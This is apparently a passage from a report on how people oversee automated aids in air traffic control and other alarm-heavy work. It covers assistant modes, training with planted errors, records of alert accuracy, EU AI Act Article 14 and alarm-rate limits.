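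The assistant chooses a mode by rating traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Each factor gets a current and a predicted rating, and the assistant takes a weighted average of the two, then uses the highest of the three averages. With equal weights, medium traffic that is about to become heavy gives (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. If that is the highest average and it passes the threshold for the middle mode but not for the strongest one, the assistant starts offering help. The threshold for returning to a lower mode is different, and the result has to stay past it for a minimum time, so the mode doesn't keep switching.

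The estimate of the controller's mental state comes from signals such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. These signals don't always agree, so CODA uses its strongest mode only when confidence in the estimate is high enough.

Veyrié and colleagues limit the assistant to tasks that don't affect the separation of aircraft, such as a routine change of transponder code or a reminder to pass on standard information. It can't take over any task for an aircraft involved in a suspected conflict. Accepting an error without checking therefore does less harm, which makes checking less necessary under the cost rule.

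The modes require different amounts of checking. In the middle mode, the controller has to stop and decide on every offer. The strongest mode avoids this by going ahead unless the controller vetoes the task, but it is meant for when the controller is busiest and least likely to use the veto. An error in that mode will often go through unchecked. It may also be hard to notice afterwards, because the controller may not remember whether they or the assistant did the task. The display is supposed to prevent this by showing which tasks are assigned to the assistant and letting the controller take them back.

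Veyrié and colleagues worked out this whole design in workshops with experienced controllers. They do not measure its effect on workload or errors, and leave the trials to a separate paper. The earlier experiment with adaptive support for controllers is a reason for caution, because more support frustrated people without lowering their workload ratings.

### Practice with errors

Displays can't do much to help an operator who has never seen the tool fail. In the life-support experiment, an early failure made students check more thoroughly, so they were better at catching errors, but it didn't reduce the effort of checking.

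A simulator can present such failures far faster than normal work does. If the tool in the earlier example makes one error every 20 shifts, a training session with three errors exposes trainees to as many as 60 shifts would. But if those three errors come among only 50 outputs, the error rate is 6% instead of the real 0.1%. Trainees may then expect far too many errors, and relax again after some weeks without any. Short sessions repeated through the year would probably work better than one long course, though the life-support experiment lasted only hours, which is too short to test this.

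The kinds of failure used in training also matter. Skitka's training on typical errors made students follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice events that the aid failed to signal. Training therefore needs to cover missed alerts as well as false alarms, for example by having trainees find a conflict that triggers no alert.

Trainers could also plant errors in real work. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that it was a test. This is fairly safe because a screener who spots the image loses only a moment. A planted conflict alert could make a controller turn a real aircraft, so air traffic control would have to run such tests only in the simulator.

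### Feedback on each aid's record

Operators also need to know how often a tool is right, and their own experience may be too small a sample to show them. The go-around model in Munich would have given the airport about 85 alerts a year at 4 miles, 87% of them correct. A controller who saw only five of these alerts would have about a 50% chance of seeing no false alarms (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50) and might conclude that the tool never gives any. A record of all the airport's alerts would correct that impression.

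Some evidence suggests that such information saves effort. The benefit was clearer in the rerouting experiment, where volunteers knew in which situations to rely on the tool, than in the drone experiment, where students had only one figure for each drone. This fits McGuirl and Sarter's argument that an overall figure doesn't help much with a particular case. A useful record would therefore list results by situation, such as level flight and level-offs, and would start again after a software update.

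Keeping the record takes work, because somebody has to find out what happened after each alert, including the ones operators ignored. Operators don't have to do this themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight in which developers look at results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Developers can easily find some errors this way, such as the conflict alerts in West Africa that came from one aircraft with two position readings. If these were removed at the source, no controller would have to check them.

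### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

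Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as dispatching emergency services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

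The Act affects air traffic control less directly. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm A&O Shearman, Articles 102 to 109 oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under other laws, including the one on civil aviation. These articles have applied since 27 July 2026.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since training did not fully protect Skitka's students or the doctors in Pakistan. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, but those pairs worked together. Two people who check separately may do better, because neither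 knows what the other has decided.

The article doesn't mention time. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively without enough time to check it, and that the duty to fit oversight to the "context of use" covers fast work. But a provider could satisfy much of the list with a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, while leaving the operator ten seconds per alert. Gaube and colleagues include available time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

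### Aviation guidance and alarm limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes somewhat closer to addressing the problem of time. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing", as quoted by Cartocci and colleagues. According to Veyrié and colleagues, its guidance on systems in which people and AI work together also covers who does which task and who has authority. But even a well-timed explanation takes time to read, and the definition doesn't ensure that the controller has that time.

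The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have numerical limits on alarm rates instead. ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage. It counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The standard also defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response, so a message that calls for no action shouldn't be an alarm.

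The intensive-care monitors in San Francisco would have exceeded these limits. They gave 187 audible alarms a day per occupied bed, so a nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 every ten minutes. The comparison gives an idea of the load, although the limits weren't written for hospitals and a nurse can recognise some alarms instantly.

A plant can meet a limit on the rate of alarms without making them more accurate. It could have six alarms an hour that are all false, or raise its thresholds until it misses real faults. Because the limit is an average, a plant with 144 alarms a day also meets the target of one every ten minutes even if 100 of them come within the same hour, when the operator most needs to tell them apart.

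Even when the number of alarms is within the limit, an operator may not have time to check them all, because that also depends on how long each check takes and how much other work there is. If a check takes two minutes, six alarms an hour take up 12 minutes and twelve take up 24. An operator whose main job fills 50 minutes of the hour can't fully check even the acceptable number. For the nurse with two patients, one-minute checks would take about 16 minutes of every hour. A hospital that wants nurses to check every alarm would need fewer alarms or enough staff to cover that time.
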